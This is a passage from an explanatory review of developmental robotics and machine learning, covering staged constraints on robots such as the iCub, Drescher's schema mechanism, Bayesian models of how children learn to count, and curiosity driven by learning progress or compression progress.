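The match with infants is loose, since they move their arms even in the womb. The robot learned its first arm movements in simulation, which protected it from damage. It went from uncoordinated movement to reaching for and grasping objects in under three hours.

Leaving the torso until late worked well because the robot's eyes and arms are both attached above the waist. When it leans forward, they move together and the learned relation between them still holds. In Simon's terms, this part of the task is nearly decomposable. The waist itself was harder because the effects of leaning and turning depend on each other, and the simple maps could not represent these effects. The researchers had to use a different learning algorithm, which they tuned by trial and error.

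They did not run the whole sequence in another order or without limits, but in related experiments on the eyes and neck, they varied how long the neck stayed locked. When both systems learned together from the start, learning was slow and the maps were sparse. When the neck stayed locked for a long time, the eyes learned quickly at first, but the neck fell behind. Releasing the neck at an intermediate time helped both. So a temporary limit can improve learning, but the benefit depends on when the limit ends.

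### Timetables, triggers and unprogrammed stages

The simplest way to end a stage is by a timetable, which removes each limit after a fixed time. The designers must then know in advance how long each skill will take, and a robot that learns slowly will move on too soon. The experimenters chose the iCub's release times during the run rather than in advance, by watching the robot's behaviour and checking how full its maps were. Lee and colleagues oppose following a fixed timetable because it would simply program an infant's observed behaviour into the robot.

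The learner's own state can also trigger the change, as in Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate. Baranes and Oudeyer (2010), in *Maturationally-Constrained Competence-Based Intrinsically Motivated Learning*, developed a more gradual version for a simulated arm with three joints. The arm sets itself a goal position and tries to reach it. Its competence on each attempt is

γ = −d<sub>end</sub> / (d<sub>start</sub> + 1)

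where d<sub>start</sub> and d<sub>end</sub> are its distances from the goal before and after the attempt. A perfect attempt scores 0. An arm that starts 20 units away and stops 4 units short scores −4/21, or about −0.19. A "maturational clock", ψ, then advances according to the rule

ψ<sub>t+1</sub> = ψ<sub>t</sub> + λ · max(0, g<sub>t</sub>)

where g<sub>t</sub> is the recent rise in average competence and λ is a small positive constant. The clock advances while the arm is improving and stops when it isn't.

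As ψ rises from 0 to 10, the joints can move further, with the joint nearest the shoulder gaining range fastest. The arm also has to be more accurate, coming within 5 units of a goal at first and within 1 by the end. When ψ reached 5, the arm also became able to correct its movements every two time steps instead of every three. The clock then almost stopped for a while as the arm adjusted, even though more frequent corrections should have been an advantage. The experiment shows that the clock responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the clock speeds up learning, because Baranes and Oudeyer did not compare the arm with one that had no limits.

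Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate moves a robot on to something harder when it stops discovering things, whereas Baranes and Oudeyer's clock gives a robot more time when it stops improving. The first method may give a harder task to a robot that is merely exploring badly. The second may hold back a robot that has stopped improving because it has mastered everything its limits allow, although chance rises in its score would still push the clock forward slowly. Designers can avoid both mistakes by measuring how well the robot performs, but then they have to decide how well it must perform before it moves on.

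Some stages appear without any timetable or trigger. Shaw and Lee, in *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, report that the iCub had to learn to control its eyes before it could start learning to control its neck, even though nobody had programmed that order. When the robot turns its head, a reflex keeps its eyes on the target, and the robot uses what it has learned about eye movements to work out what the head movement did. It therefore has little to learn from until it can control its eyes. Law and colleagues could leave neck learning switched on throughout, and it began once the robot had enough control of its eyes. This is good evidence that one skill can prepare another, because the order came from the task itself. Designed limits can still help, since Shaw and Lee also found that releasing the neck at the right time made learning more efficient.

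### Freeing the joints gradually

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein suggested that people learning a movement first hold some joints stiff, then free them as they improve. When infants begin to reach, they similarly lock the elbow and lean with the torso to change how far the hand goes.

Lungarella and Berthouze's swinging robot only partly supports this idea, because it had to alternate between freezing and freeing its joints once the researchers disturbed it. This was probably because a setting that worked while the other joints were locked stopped working once they could move and the robot was being pulled about.

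This alternation is a problem for any method that only removes limits. Baranes and Oudeyer's clock, for example, could not produce it, because the clock can stop but never runs backwards. Lee and colleagues allow for a robot to return to an earlier stage when gaps in its experience prevent it from learning an action. Law and colleagues suggest that the iCub's arms and torso could take turns learning, but did not test this.

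### Baby Sophia

More recent work compares staged training directly with the alternatives. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated infant to touch as many parts of its own body as possible. It had 17,175 touch sensors, which the researchers grouped into body parts to make the signals manageable. The infant learned by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to rewards become more likely. It earned 5 points the first time it touched a part and 1 point for the first touch in each later episode. Further touches to the same part earned less and less, and after about ten they lost it points, which encouraged it to touch other parts.

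The training had two phases. For the first 4 million steps, every episode began with the body in the same pose. For the next 4 million, each began in a random pose. Zarifis and colleagues compared this curriculum with 8 million steps of either kind alone, then tested all three infants from random poses:

| Training | Body parts touched, out of 34 | Test score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same pose, then random poses | 32 | 0.85 |
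| Same pose only | 26 | 0.72 |
| Random poses only | 24 | 0.68 |

All three infants had the same amount of training, but the one trained from a single pose was at a disadvantage in the test because it had never started from any other. The comparison between staged and random-only training is more informative. The random-only infant did worse than the staged one, even though it had spent twice as long on the kind of episode used in the test.

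However, Zarifis and colleagues give only one result for each method. Reinforcement learning can vary considerably from run to run, so some of the difference may be luck. The researchers also did not try reversing the phases or mixing the two kinds of episode throughout. A comparison with mixed training is important because Wang and colleagues proved that, on their artificial task, it could work as well as going from easy to hard. The *Baby Sophia* result is promising evidence that staging helps, but it is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that staged learning is "critical" for robust skills.

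In a second experiment, training in stages failed to teach the infant to watch both hands. It practised with each arm separately for 175,000 steps, then with both for 1.5 million. By the end it kept its left hand in view of both eyes at least 98 percent of the time, but hardly ever saw its right hand. Seeing both hands with both eyes would have earned it 2 points per step instead of 0.5. Watching one hand was already a fairly good solution, and Zarifis and colleagues think the infant explored too little to discover the better one. They did not train an infant with both arms from the start, so it is unclear whether the early stages contributed to the problem.

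### Evolving the order instead of copying it

Designers can also let a computer search for a good order. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the rewards that motivate a learner. The learners were simple agents in small grid worlds, where they had to find a key and unlock a door. In one world they then had to reach a target square, and in the other they had to pick up a ball. Besides the reward for finishing the task, they could receive three bonuses:

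- agency, for any action that changes the agent's own state, such as moving or turning
- novelty, which is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth
- reactivity, which increases as the agent gets closer to the goal.

These stand for motives that are prominent in newborns, older infants and adolescents respectively. The total reward at time t is

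r(t) = r<sub>task</sub> + 0.003 × [α(t) · agency + β(t) · novelty + γ(t) · reactivity]

and the schedule consists of the three changing weights, α, β and γ. Evolutionary algorithms generated candidate schedules, trained an agent with each one, and used the most successful to generate more. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained agents with the best schedules in ten runs each, and compared them with several alternatives:

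| Schedule | Average score, target square | Average score, ball |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best evolved schedule for each task | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The same order reversed | 0 | 0.628 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |

The human order failed completely. All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest bonus, and none followed the human order. Copying the order of human development therefore does not guarantee success, at least in these tasks.

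The order may not be the main reason for the failure, however, because equal weights also scored zero on both tasks. The bonuses may have been too large. With a weight of 1, an agent could turn on the spot for 333 steps and collect about 1 point in agency bonuses, as much as the maximum reward for the task, which would leave it little incentive to finish. The evolutionary algorithms could adjust the size of the bonuses as well as their order, so they could avoid this problem.

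The advantage of the evolved schedules is also uncertain. On the target-square task, the best one beat the task reward alone by 0.076, or about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference was smaller on the ball task, where two of the four evolutionary algorithms produced schedules that averaged only 0.266. One of the ten runs also used the same random seed as the search, which slightly favours the evolved schedules. The clearest result is that a badly chosen developmental schedule can be much worse than having no schedule.

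These experiments changed what the agents were rewarded for, while the iCub's limits changed what it could sense and do. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba cites a study closer to the iCub's case, in which Arditi and colleagues (2025) gradually expanded what a learning agent could observe. They found that the agent learned faster and ended up performing better.

### Beyond reaching and grasping

Meng and colleagues argue that a robot that has built up its own skills in stages should be able to go on to new ones. They acknowledge that engineers could solve the same tasks, such as reaching, without stages by using existing mathematical methods, but they argue that such solutions suit only one task.

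These experiments hardly test whether an early advantage in controlling the eyes and arms lasts as the robot learns more complex skills. The longest iCub run lasted less than four hours and ended with the robot stacking objects. In the shorter run, the robot came close to using a tool when it pressed down while still holding an object, but nothing happened, so it learned nothing from the action. None of the experiments continued to skills such as planning a long task or using language, where the early advantage might disappear.

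A fair test of learning in stages would start with two robots that reach equally well, only one of which learned in stages. Researchers would teach both the same new skill, such as using a stick to pull in a distant object, and repeat the experiment enough times to rule out luck. If the staged robot learned faster, learning in stages would have taught it more than how to reach.

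## How can old skills become the parts of new ones?

A learner can build on a skill only if it can treat the skill as a single part of something larger. An infant who had to attend to every joint while reaching could hardly plan to pull a towel to get the toy lying on it. Some new abilities also require new concepts, such as the idea that an object still exists when nobody can see it. Researchers have written programs that combine their own skills and form concepts of this kind, though mostly in very simple worlds.

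### Drescher's schema mechanism

Gary Drescher's *Made-Up Minds* (1991) describes a program that learns about a small simulated world in a way modelled on Piaget's account of infancy. The world is a seven-by-seven grid containing two objects and a body with one hand and a movable gaze. The program has ten actions, which move the hand or the gaze one square in any of four directions, or open or close the hand. About 140 on-off signals register such things as the hand's position and whether something is touching it. According to Ramstad's *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993), the program starts with no information about which signals relate to which actions.

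The program stores what it learns in schemas. A schema consists of a context, an action and a result, and it predicts that taking the action in that context will produce the result. It is not an instruction to take the action. The program also records how often each prediction comes true.

At first there are ten schemas, one for each action, with no context or result. The program fills them in by a method called marginal attribution, which works like this for grasping:

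1. The program compares how often each signal turns on after a grasp and after other actions. The signal for holding something turns on much more often after a grasp, so the program creates the schema "grasp → holding something".
2. This schema often fails because there is nothing to grasp. The program compares its success rate when each of the other signals is on and when it is off. Grasping works far more often when something is touching the left edge of the hand, where the fingers are, so the program creates "touch on the left, grasp → holding something".
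3. The program can add further conditions in the same way, as long as each one makes the prediction more reliable.

Adding one condition at a time saves an enormous amount of searching. A context can require each of the 140 signals to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives 3<sup>140</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>67</sup>, possible contexts, but the program has only about 280 candidates to compare at each step. Like Simon's burglar listening for clicks, the program needs each correct condition to make a noticeable difference by itself. If a result followed only when exactly one of two signals was on, neither signal might make a difference by itself, and the program would miss the rule.

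Reliable schemas can become parts of new actions. When the result of one schema supplies the context of another, the program can chain them. It can then treat all the chains that lead to one result as a single action, such as "bring the hand to this square". This action works from many starting points, and the program builds new schemas around it just as it did around the original ten actions.

### Representing an unseen object

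Each object moves by itself among four squares, about once every 200 time steps. Suppose the program has the schema "bring the hand to this square → feel something on the left". Overall, the schema succeeds about a quarter of the time, and if the gaze is elsewhere, the program has no signal that shows whether it will succeed now. But successes come in runs, because the object seldom moves. If it has a 1 in 200 chance of moving at each step, then ten steps after the hand has felt it, the chance that it has not moved is (199/200)<sup>10</sup>, or about 95 percent.

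The program looks for schemas like this one, which are unreliable in general but reliable soon after a success. For each, it creates a new signal, which Drescher calls a synthetic item, to stand for the unknown condition that makes the schema work. It turns the item on when the schema succeeds and off when the schema fails. If no new evidence arrives for about as long as the condition usually lasts, it marks the item as unknown. Evidence can also come from another sense. Once the program has learned that the hand could feel an object it sees at the square, seeing one there is enough to turn the item on.

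The item now means something like "there is an object here to touch", even when the program is neither touching the object nor looking at it. The program can use the item in further schemas. For example, Drescher's program learned that when the item for a certain square was on, moving its gaze there would bring an object into view. It could use what it had felt earlier to predict what it would see.

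The program reproduced several early milestones in infants' understanding of lasting objects. The run took about a day on a parallel computer with more than four thousand processors and ended when the memory was full. Guerin (2011), in *Learning like a baby*, regards the synthetic item as an approximation to the concept of an object, because it is generally on when an object is present. It falls short of a child's concept because, for instance, the item for one square does not imply that an object that has left the square must be somewhere else. Guerin also thinks the world was too simple for the program to acquire common sense, and the program was too inefficient to cope with a richer world.

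Ramstad rebuilt the program from Drescher's published descriptions and ran it twenty times, choosing actions at random. The runs confirmed eleven of the twelve kinds of schema they could test, so this basic knowledge did not depend on a carefully chosen order of experience. In nine runs, the program also learned that closing the hand works best if the hand starts open, because a closed hand opens by itself after three time steps. But Ramstad left out the program's ability to use its own new actions, which Drescher's main results with synthetic items depended on, so the runs did not test the part of the program that forms new concepts. Guerin reports that Harold Chaput later used a more efficient design to reproduce everything Drescher's program could do. Chaput's program learned at one level until its knowledge was stable, then stopped revising that level and moved on to the next.

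### A robot that works out its own senses

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave their learning program less built-in knowledge. It controlled a simulated robot in a room six metres by four and received 29 unlabelled numbers from the robot's sensors. Twenty-four came from a ring of distance sensors, one of them broken, and the rest from a battery gauge and a compass. The program could send two numbers to the motors, which drove the left and right treads, but it had no information about what those numbers did.

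The program began by moving at random for five minutes. It then compared every pair of sensors, using the average difference between their readings:

d<sub>ij</sub> = average over time of |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>|

where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the readings of sensors i and j. Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so their readings are similar and d<sub>ij</sub> is small. The program also compared how often each sensor gave high, low and middling readings. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring may differ a great deal, but each resembles its neighbours, and by following these resemblances from one sensor to the next the program put all 23 working distance sensors into one group. It left every other sensor by itself.

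Next it arranged points so that the distance between any two matched d<sub>ij</sub> as closely as possible. It found that two dimensions were enough, and the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor was. When Pierce and Kuipers replaced the ring with a camera with five rows of five light sensors, the same method recovered the square grid.

The program needed this layout to learn what its motors did. When the robot turns, the pattern of near and far readings moves around the ring, but the program can detect this movement only if it has a record of which sensors are next to each other. The program tried 32 different motor commands in many places and used the layout to measure the average movement each one produced. It then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find a few basic movements that could be combined to give all the others. These were turning and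 moving forwards or backwards, and the program worked out how to produce each.

The program learned to navigate last. It learned to predict how its movements would change what it sensed, and used these predictions to drive until a sensor reading reached a chosen value or to follow a path along which a reading stayed the same. These behaviours let it treat the room as a limited set of situations with a few possible actions in each, which is much easier to map than a continuous world.

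An early result is clearly necessary for a later one here, at least with these methods. However, Pierce and Kuipers supplied the methods and decided when the program would use each one, and they describe their work as one path to the goal among others. They also assumed that only the robot moved in the room and that the sensors had no random errors. In a later paper, *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues call the problem the program solved "a very restricted version" of the general one.

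### From touch to imitation

In *Staged Development of Robot Skills*, Ugur, Nagai and colleagues (2015) used a real robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot could already find objects with a depth camera and swing its hand towards them. It also had a reflex that closed the hand when something touched the palm.

In the first stage, the robot swung at an object many times, aiming at points up to ten centimetres from its centre. Each time, it made a four-second record of when its palm and fingers touched the object. The palm sensors broke during the experiment, so the researchers calculated contact from the positions of the hand and the object. A program grouped records with similar patterns of contact, and each group became a behaviour, such as pushing or grasping, that nobody had defined for the robot.

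In the second stage, the robot used both the behaviours from the first stage and that stage's standard for judging them. It tried each behaviour on objects of different shapes and sizes and marked its own attempts. For example, it counted a grasp as a failure if it felt more like a push. From these attempts it learned to tell by looking which behaviours would work on an object, and to predict how each would change the object's position and appearance.

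The third stage used these predictions for imitation. While a person moved an object, the robot picked out intermediate positions as subgoals, then looked for a behaviour that it predicted would achieve each one, so it did not need to copy the person's arm movements. But it could miss an important subgoal. If someone simply slid a rod into a ring, the robot might try to do the same and push the ring away. Parents often exaggerate their movements and pause between them when they show an infant how to do something. When a teacher did this for the robot, it could find the missing subgoals and get the rod into the ring.

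For simplicity, Ugur and colleagues did not let the robot revise earlier skills while it learned later ones. This kept the earlier skills stable, but a poor grouping of movements in the first stage would have affected every later stage. The robot also reused each behaviour as a whole. It could follow a push with a grasp, but it could not use part of a push in a new behaviour.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, make a similar criticism of more recent systems. One of their examples is Voyager, in which a language model stores skills as program code and combines them to reach new goals. They argue that such systems mostly replay a skill when a similar situation comes up, and seldom break it down into smaller operations that would be useful elsewhere.

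### How children learn number words

Many children can recite the number words up to "six" or beyond before they know what the words mean. At the next step, a child can give exactly one toy when asked for one, but gives a handful when asked for any larger number. Some months later the child also understands "two", and then "three". After about a year, at around age three and a half, the child seems to work out all the remaining words at once, and can count out five or eight toys on request.

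The psychologist Susan Carey argues that this is a real change in what children can think. Before they learn to talk, infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, and can tell larger collections apart if their sizes differ enough. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Carey (2004) wants to explain how children come to do so, because some researchers doubt that any learning mechanism could produce such a change.

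Carey proposes a mechanism called "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A child first memorises the number words in order, without knowing their numerical meaning. Separately, the child learns to match "one" to a mental picture of a single thing, "two" to a picture of two things, and so on. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing to the picture, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), Carey concludes that such episodes produce systems of representation more powerful than the ones they came from.

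Critics found this account vague, and some found it circular. Lance Rips and colleagues pointed out that a child who knows only "one", "two" and "three" has no evidence against a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. They argued that the child must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers to choose the right pattern.

### A program that learns to count

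Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered with a working model. It treats the meaning of the number words as a small computer program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. The learner has to put this program together from fifteen basic operations, or primitives:

| Kind | What the primitives do |
|---|---|
| Small sets | Test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members |
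| Operations on sets | Join two sets, find their shared members, remove one set from another, pick out a single member |
| Logic | And, or, not, if |
| Counting list | Give the next word, give the previous word, test whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | Run the whole program again on another set |

The data are examples of number words, each used for a set of objects. Their frequencies are realistic, so small numbers come up most often. The learner rates each possible program h by Bayes' rule:

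P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) × P(h)

P(h) is higher for short programs and for programs that reuse their parts. P(data | h) is higher for programs that predict the words people used.

A child who understands only "one" and "two" corresponds to a program that tests for sets of one and two and has no definite answer for anything larger. The program for counting is

count(S) = "one" if S has one member; otherwise, the word after count(S with one member removed)

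Given three ducks, it sets one aside and tries to count the other two. To do that, it sets another aside, leaving a single duck, which it counts as "one". The word after "one" is "two", which is the count for the pair, and the word after that is "three", which is the count for all the ducks.

With realistic data, the model goes through three or four levels like those of children, and at each level it has no specific meaning for the higher number words. After learning "three" or "four", it suddenly switches to the general rule. Gradual evidence can cause this sudden switch. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two-word program starts out 1,000 times as probable as the counting program, but each new example with a larger set is ten times as probable under the counting program. After two examples, the two-word program is still ten times as probable as the counting program. After four, the counting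 program is ten times as probable as the two-word program.

The model is also not open to the charge of circularity, because nothing in it guarantees the natural numbers. It can express number systems that start again after ten, and it learns them if the data support them. Its success shows that a learner could learn to count from such data, but not that children do it this way. Its primitives include tests for exactly one, two and three, which probably helps to explain why it learns about three number words separately before it generalises. The same researchers, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, acknowledge in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016) that models of this kind usually assume their primitives in advance.

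The model also differs from Carey's account, in which a child must know the meanings of the first few number words to notice the pattern. In the model, every combination of primitives is a candidate from the beginning, and the learner adopts the counting program when it explains the data best. The counting program does not contain the two-word program, and the learner can reach it without ever having believed the two-word program. The model therefore reproduces children's stages without showing that the early ones make the last one possible.

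### Can a learner acquire a concept it cannot express?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. In his view, people learn a concept by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. A child who guesses that an unfamiliar word means "red and round" must already be able to think of things as red and round. Fodor concluded that learning can only select among concepts the child can already express.

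Carey (2014) takes up two challenges from Fodor. One is to show how learning could increase a mind's expressive power, the range of things it can represent. The other is to refute what Carey calls "Mad Dog Nativism", the thesis that every concept we express with a simple word, such as "truck", is innate. Carey replies that children can acquire new primitives, symbols that are not defined in terms of concepts they already have. When children memorise the counting list, for example, they learn "seven" as a new symbol whose only content is its place in the list. They learn its numerical meaning later.

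The philosopher Georges Rey objects that this may show only when children begin to use a concept, and that they could have had it all along. Rey also argues that Carey has not dealt with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Any set of observations fits endlessly many rules, so something must explain why the child chooses the right one. The number-word model has an answer to the riddle, since it favours simple rules until the data count against them. But it doesn't support Carey on expressive power, because its learner could express the counting rule before it saw any data, as Fodor says it must.

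Drescher's program learns to represent more than it could at first, which makes it a better candidate for a counterexample, but it can't represent more than its design allowed. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) says that the program's new elements, called synthetic items, represent states that "are not mere logical combinations of other represented states". This is true of the signals at any one moment, because no combination of them reveals whether an unseen object is still in its place. But Guerin cites work by Michael Holmes and Charles Isbell pointing out that a synthetic item summarizes what happened earlier. A system that could refer to its past signals could express much the same thing. Drescher also gave the program the general form of every synthetic item, "the condition under which this schema works", and left it to find the instances.

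None of these programs refutes Fodor, then, if expressive power means everything a system could represent with unlimited time and memory. Even a very simple programming language can express any computation in that sense. But a learner also has to find the right combination, and concepts it has already learned can make this much easier. Suppose a new concept consists of six primitives in a particular order, and the learner has fifteen to choose from. There are 15<sup>6</sup>, or about 11.4 million, sequences to search. If the learner already knows three of those primitives as a single unit, it needs a sequence of only four parts, chosen from sixteen, which leaves 16<sup>4</sup>, or 65,536, possibilities, about 174 times fewer.

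The unit helps only if the new concept contains it. Otherwise, the learner still needs six parts but now has sixteen to choose from at each step, so the search grows to 16.8 million sequences, nearly 50% more than without the unit.

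## How can a learner choose what to learn next?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the learner would practise and when. This is impractical for a robot that must learn thousands of skills over its lifetime. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, add that researchers often misjudge how hard a task is, since one that looks easy to a person may be hard for the robot's learning program. They wanted the robot to find its own order, as children largely do in play. To do so, it needs some way to measure which activity is worth practising.

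### Why surprise is a poor guide

An obvious way to choose is by surprise. The robot predicts the result of each action and favours the actions it predicts worst, on the assumption that it has most to learn from them. This works well if the robot can learn to predict everything around it. But if a television is showing random static, the robot can never predict the next picture, so its errors stay high and it keeps watching. A robot that looks for novelty has the same problem, since the static never repeats itself. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, but other unpredictable events can cause it too. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce off.

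Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trace the problem to two kinds of uncertainty. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from the learner's ignorance, but not the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world. Both cause large errors at first, and Hou and colleagues consider exploring well despite such noise an open problem.

Choosing tasks of medium difficulty is not a complete solution either, because some of these tasks can't be learned. A learner that guesses the results of coin tosses will be right about half the time but will never improve.

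### Learning progress

A more useful sign is that errors are falling. Learning progress is the fall in a learner's average error on an activity between an earlier window of attempts and a recent one. Oudeyer and colleagues calculate it as

L(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

ē(t) = [e(t) + e(t − 1) + … + e(t − θ)] / (θ + 1)

where e(t) is the squared error on attempt t, and ē(t) is the average of the latest θ + 1 errors. They typically set θ to 25 and τ to 15, so each average covers 26 attempts, and the earlier window ends 15 attempts before the recent one.

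Suppose a robot has three activities to choose from:

| Activity | Average error, earlier | Average error, recent | Learning progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropping a ball (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pushing a toy car (improving) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Watching static (pure noise) | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.01 |

A robot guided by surprise would watch the static, because its prediction error is highest there, while a robot guided by learning progress would push the car. Once its predictions of the car's movements stopped improving, it would switch to another activity in which it had begun to improve.

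The robot compares averages because its errors on the static go up and down by chance. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the robot compared single attempts, they would typically differ by about 0.14, which is more than its real progress with the car. Averaging over 26 attempts shrinks the chance differences to about 0.02.

The infants who looked longest at moderately predictable events may have been following a signal like this, but a simple preference for moderate surprise would also explain their behaviour.

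### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

A robot also has to compare like with like. If the robot in the example stopped watching static and started dropping the ball, its latest error would fall from about 0.9 to 0.02, although it had learned nothing. A program that compared all recent errors with all earlier ones would reward it for switching. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore measure progress separately for each kind of situation, and their program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, has to work out for itself what the kinds are:

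1. After each action, the program stores what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. At first, all these records belong to one region. When a region has 250 records, the program divides it in two at some value of one sensor or one setting of the action. It picks the value that makes the results within each part as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, called an expert, which learns only from the records in that region. In the experiments, the expert found the most similar past case and predicted the same result. The program keeps a list of each expert's errors and calculates learning progress from it.
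4. To choose an action, the program lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress. Some of the time, typically 35 percent, it picks an action at random instead, so it can discover progress elsewhere.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the program on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds that affected a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. Sounds in a third made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. The robot acted at random for about 250 steps, until the program first divided its records. The robot then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, whose effect was easiest to predict, and later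 on those that made it stop. It seldom made the sounds that caused random movement.

In 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned to predict the toy's distance after the "stop" sounds about 2.6 times faster than a robot that always acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first, while the curious robot concentrated on the easy sounds. Part of the curious robot's later advantage came from making the "stop" sounds more often. Once it had turned to them, it made them 85 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for the random robot. The experiment shows that avoiding noise and what has already been learned helps a learner, but not that learning the easy sounds first made the harder ones easier to learn.

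### The Playground Experiment

The same researchers then put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. Five numbers, including the angle of the leg and the depth of the crouch, controlled these movements. Three on-off sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. The robot wasn't told how its movements affected the sensors, or that it could bite one toy and set another swinging. Each action took about a second, and a run lasted nearly a day.

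In one run, the robot went through these activities:

1. It acted at random.
2. It mostly moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It moved its head around one of the objects, which went in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that it could get into its mouth, often successfully.
7. It bashed the toy that could swing, while looking at it.

Nobody programmed this order or rewarded the robot for biting or bashing a toy. The order roughly follows the number of settings the robot has to choose, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

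Other runs differed in detail. To find out how much, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the playground on them, and ran the program in this model 200 times. In 34 percent of the runs, the robot started with looking, and it both bit and bashed without direction before aiming these actions at the right toy. In every run it reached a period when it repeatedly bit successfully, and in 78 percent it reached one when it repeatedly bashed successfully. Biting usually came before bashing, but in some runs bashing came first, and in one the robot bashed the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else.

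The robot therefore went through stages even though its designers set no timetable and imposed no limits to remove later. But these stages are weaker evidence for developmental bootstrapping than they may seem. Each expert learns only from its own region, so what the robot learns about biting hardly helps it predict the results of bashing. The activities appear in order of difficulty, which can happen even if none of them prepares the robot for the next.

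The playground also made learning easier. The designers supplied the three movements, and the toys came to rest after every action, so the robot never had to deal with the effects of its earlier actions. The program chose each action based only on the progress it predicted from that action, so it could not have planned a walk across the room to reach a more instructive toy.

### Compression progress

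The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding improvement some years earlier. In 1990 he described a system that rewarded itself for prediction errors, and in 1991 he replaced this with a reward for improvements in prediction, because of the noise problem. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, states the idea in terms of data compression. A learner keeps a record of everything it has sensed and done, and looks for regularities that let it store the record in fewer bits. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

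r = C(p<sub>old</sub>, h) − C(p<sub>new</sub>, h)

where h is the whole history so far, and C(p, h) is the number of bits that the compression program p needs to store it.

Suppose a lamp alternates between on and off, and a learner has recorded 1,000 observations of it at one bit each. If the learner notices the pattern and can state it in 40 bits, it earns a reward of 960, the number of bits saved. Watching the lamp longer earns it almost nothing more. The learner also gets little reward from a dark room, because it can compress that record almost completely from the start, and none from white noise, because it can never compress it.

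Whether something counts as noise depends partly on the learner. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical method even though a short program can generate them all. A learner that could not discover such a program would treat the digits as noise.

Schmidhuber's method differs from Oudeyer and colleagues' mainly in the data used for the comparison. Oudeyer and colleagues compare a robot's errors on recent attempts with its errors on earlier ones. If the robot has lately been pushing a heavy toy that barely moves, its errors may fall simply because the task has become easier. Schmidhuber's method rules this out by testing the old and new compressors on the same history. His measure also counts everything a discovery explains, including old data. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, made it possible to compress many earlier observations of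 falling objects. But testing compressors on a whole lifetime of data takes a great deal of computation, and Schmidhuber leaves open how to measure progress accurately without doing so often.

Hou and colleagues make a similar comparison with less computation. They train a second neural network to estimate how large an error the previous version of the predictor would have made on the current observation. The reward is this estimate minus the current predictor's actual error, with both on a logarithmic scale. For noise, the two should be about equal, so the reward should be close to zero. They tested the method on noisy images, a three-dimensional maze and Atari video games. Their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than agents using existing methods.

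### Thousands of goals

The robot dog had only a few activities to compare, but an agent that receives its goals in words may have many thousands, and measuring progress on all of them takes a lot of testing. Testing an agent once on each of 25,000 goals after every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes for each practice episode. The agent could instead estimate its progress from practice, but if it spread 500,000 episodes evenly across the goals, it would try each one only 20 times. To get around this, researchers have often sorted similar goals into groups by hand.

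In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead had a small language model, with about 250 million parameters, learn to predict its own progress. The model acted in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where the harder goals include the steps of the easier ones. For example, to grow a lion, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the lion cub. Most goals are impossible because something they require, such as water, is missing.

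| Kind of goal | Share of goals | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |
| Impossible | 80% | – |

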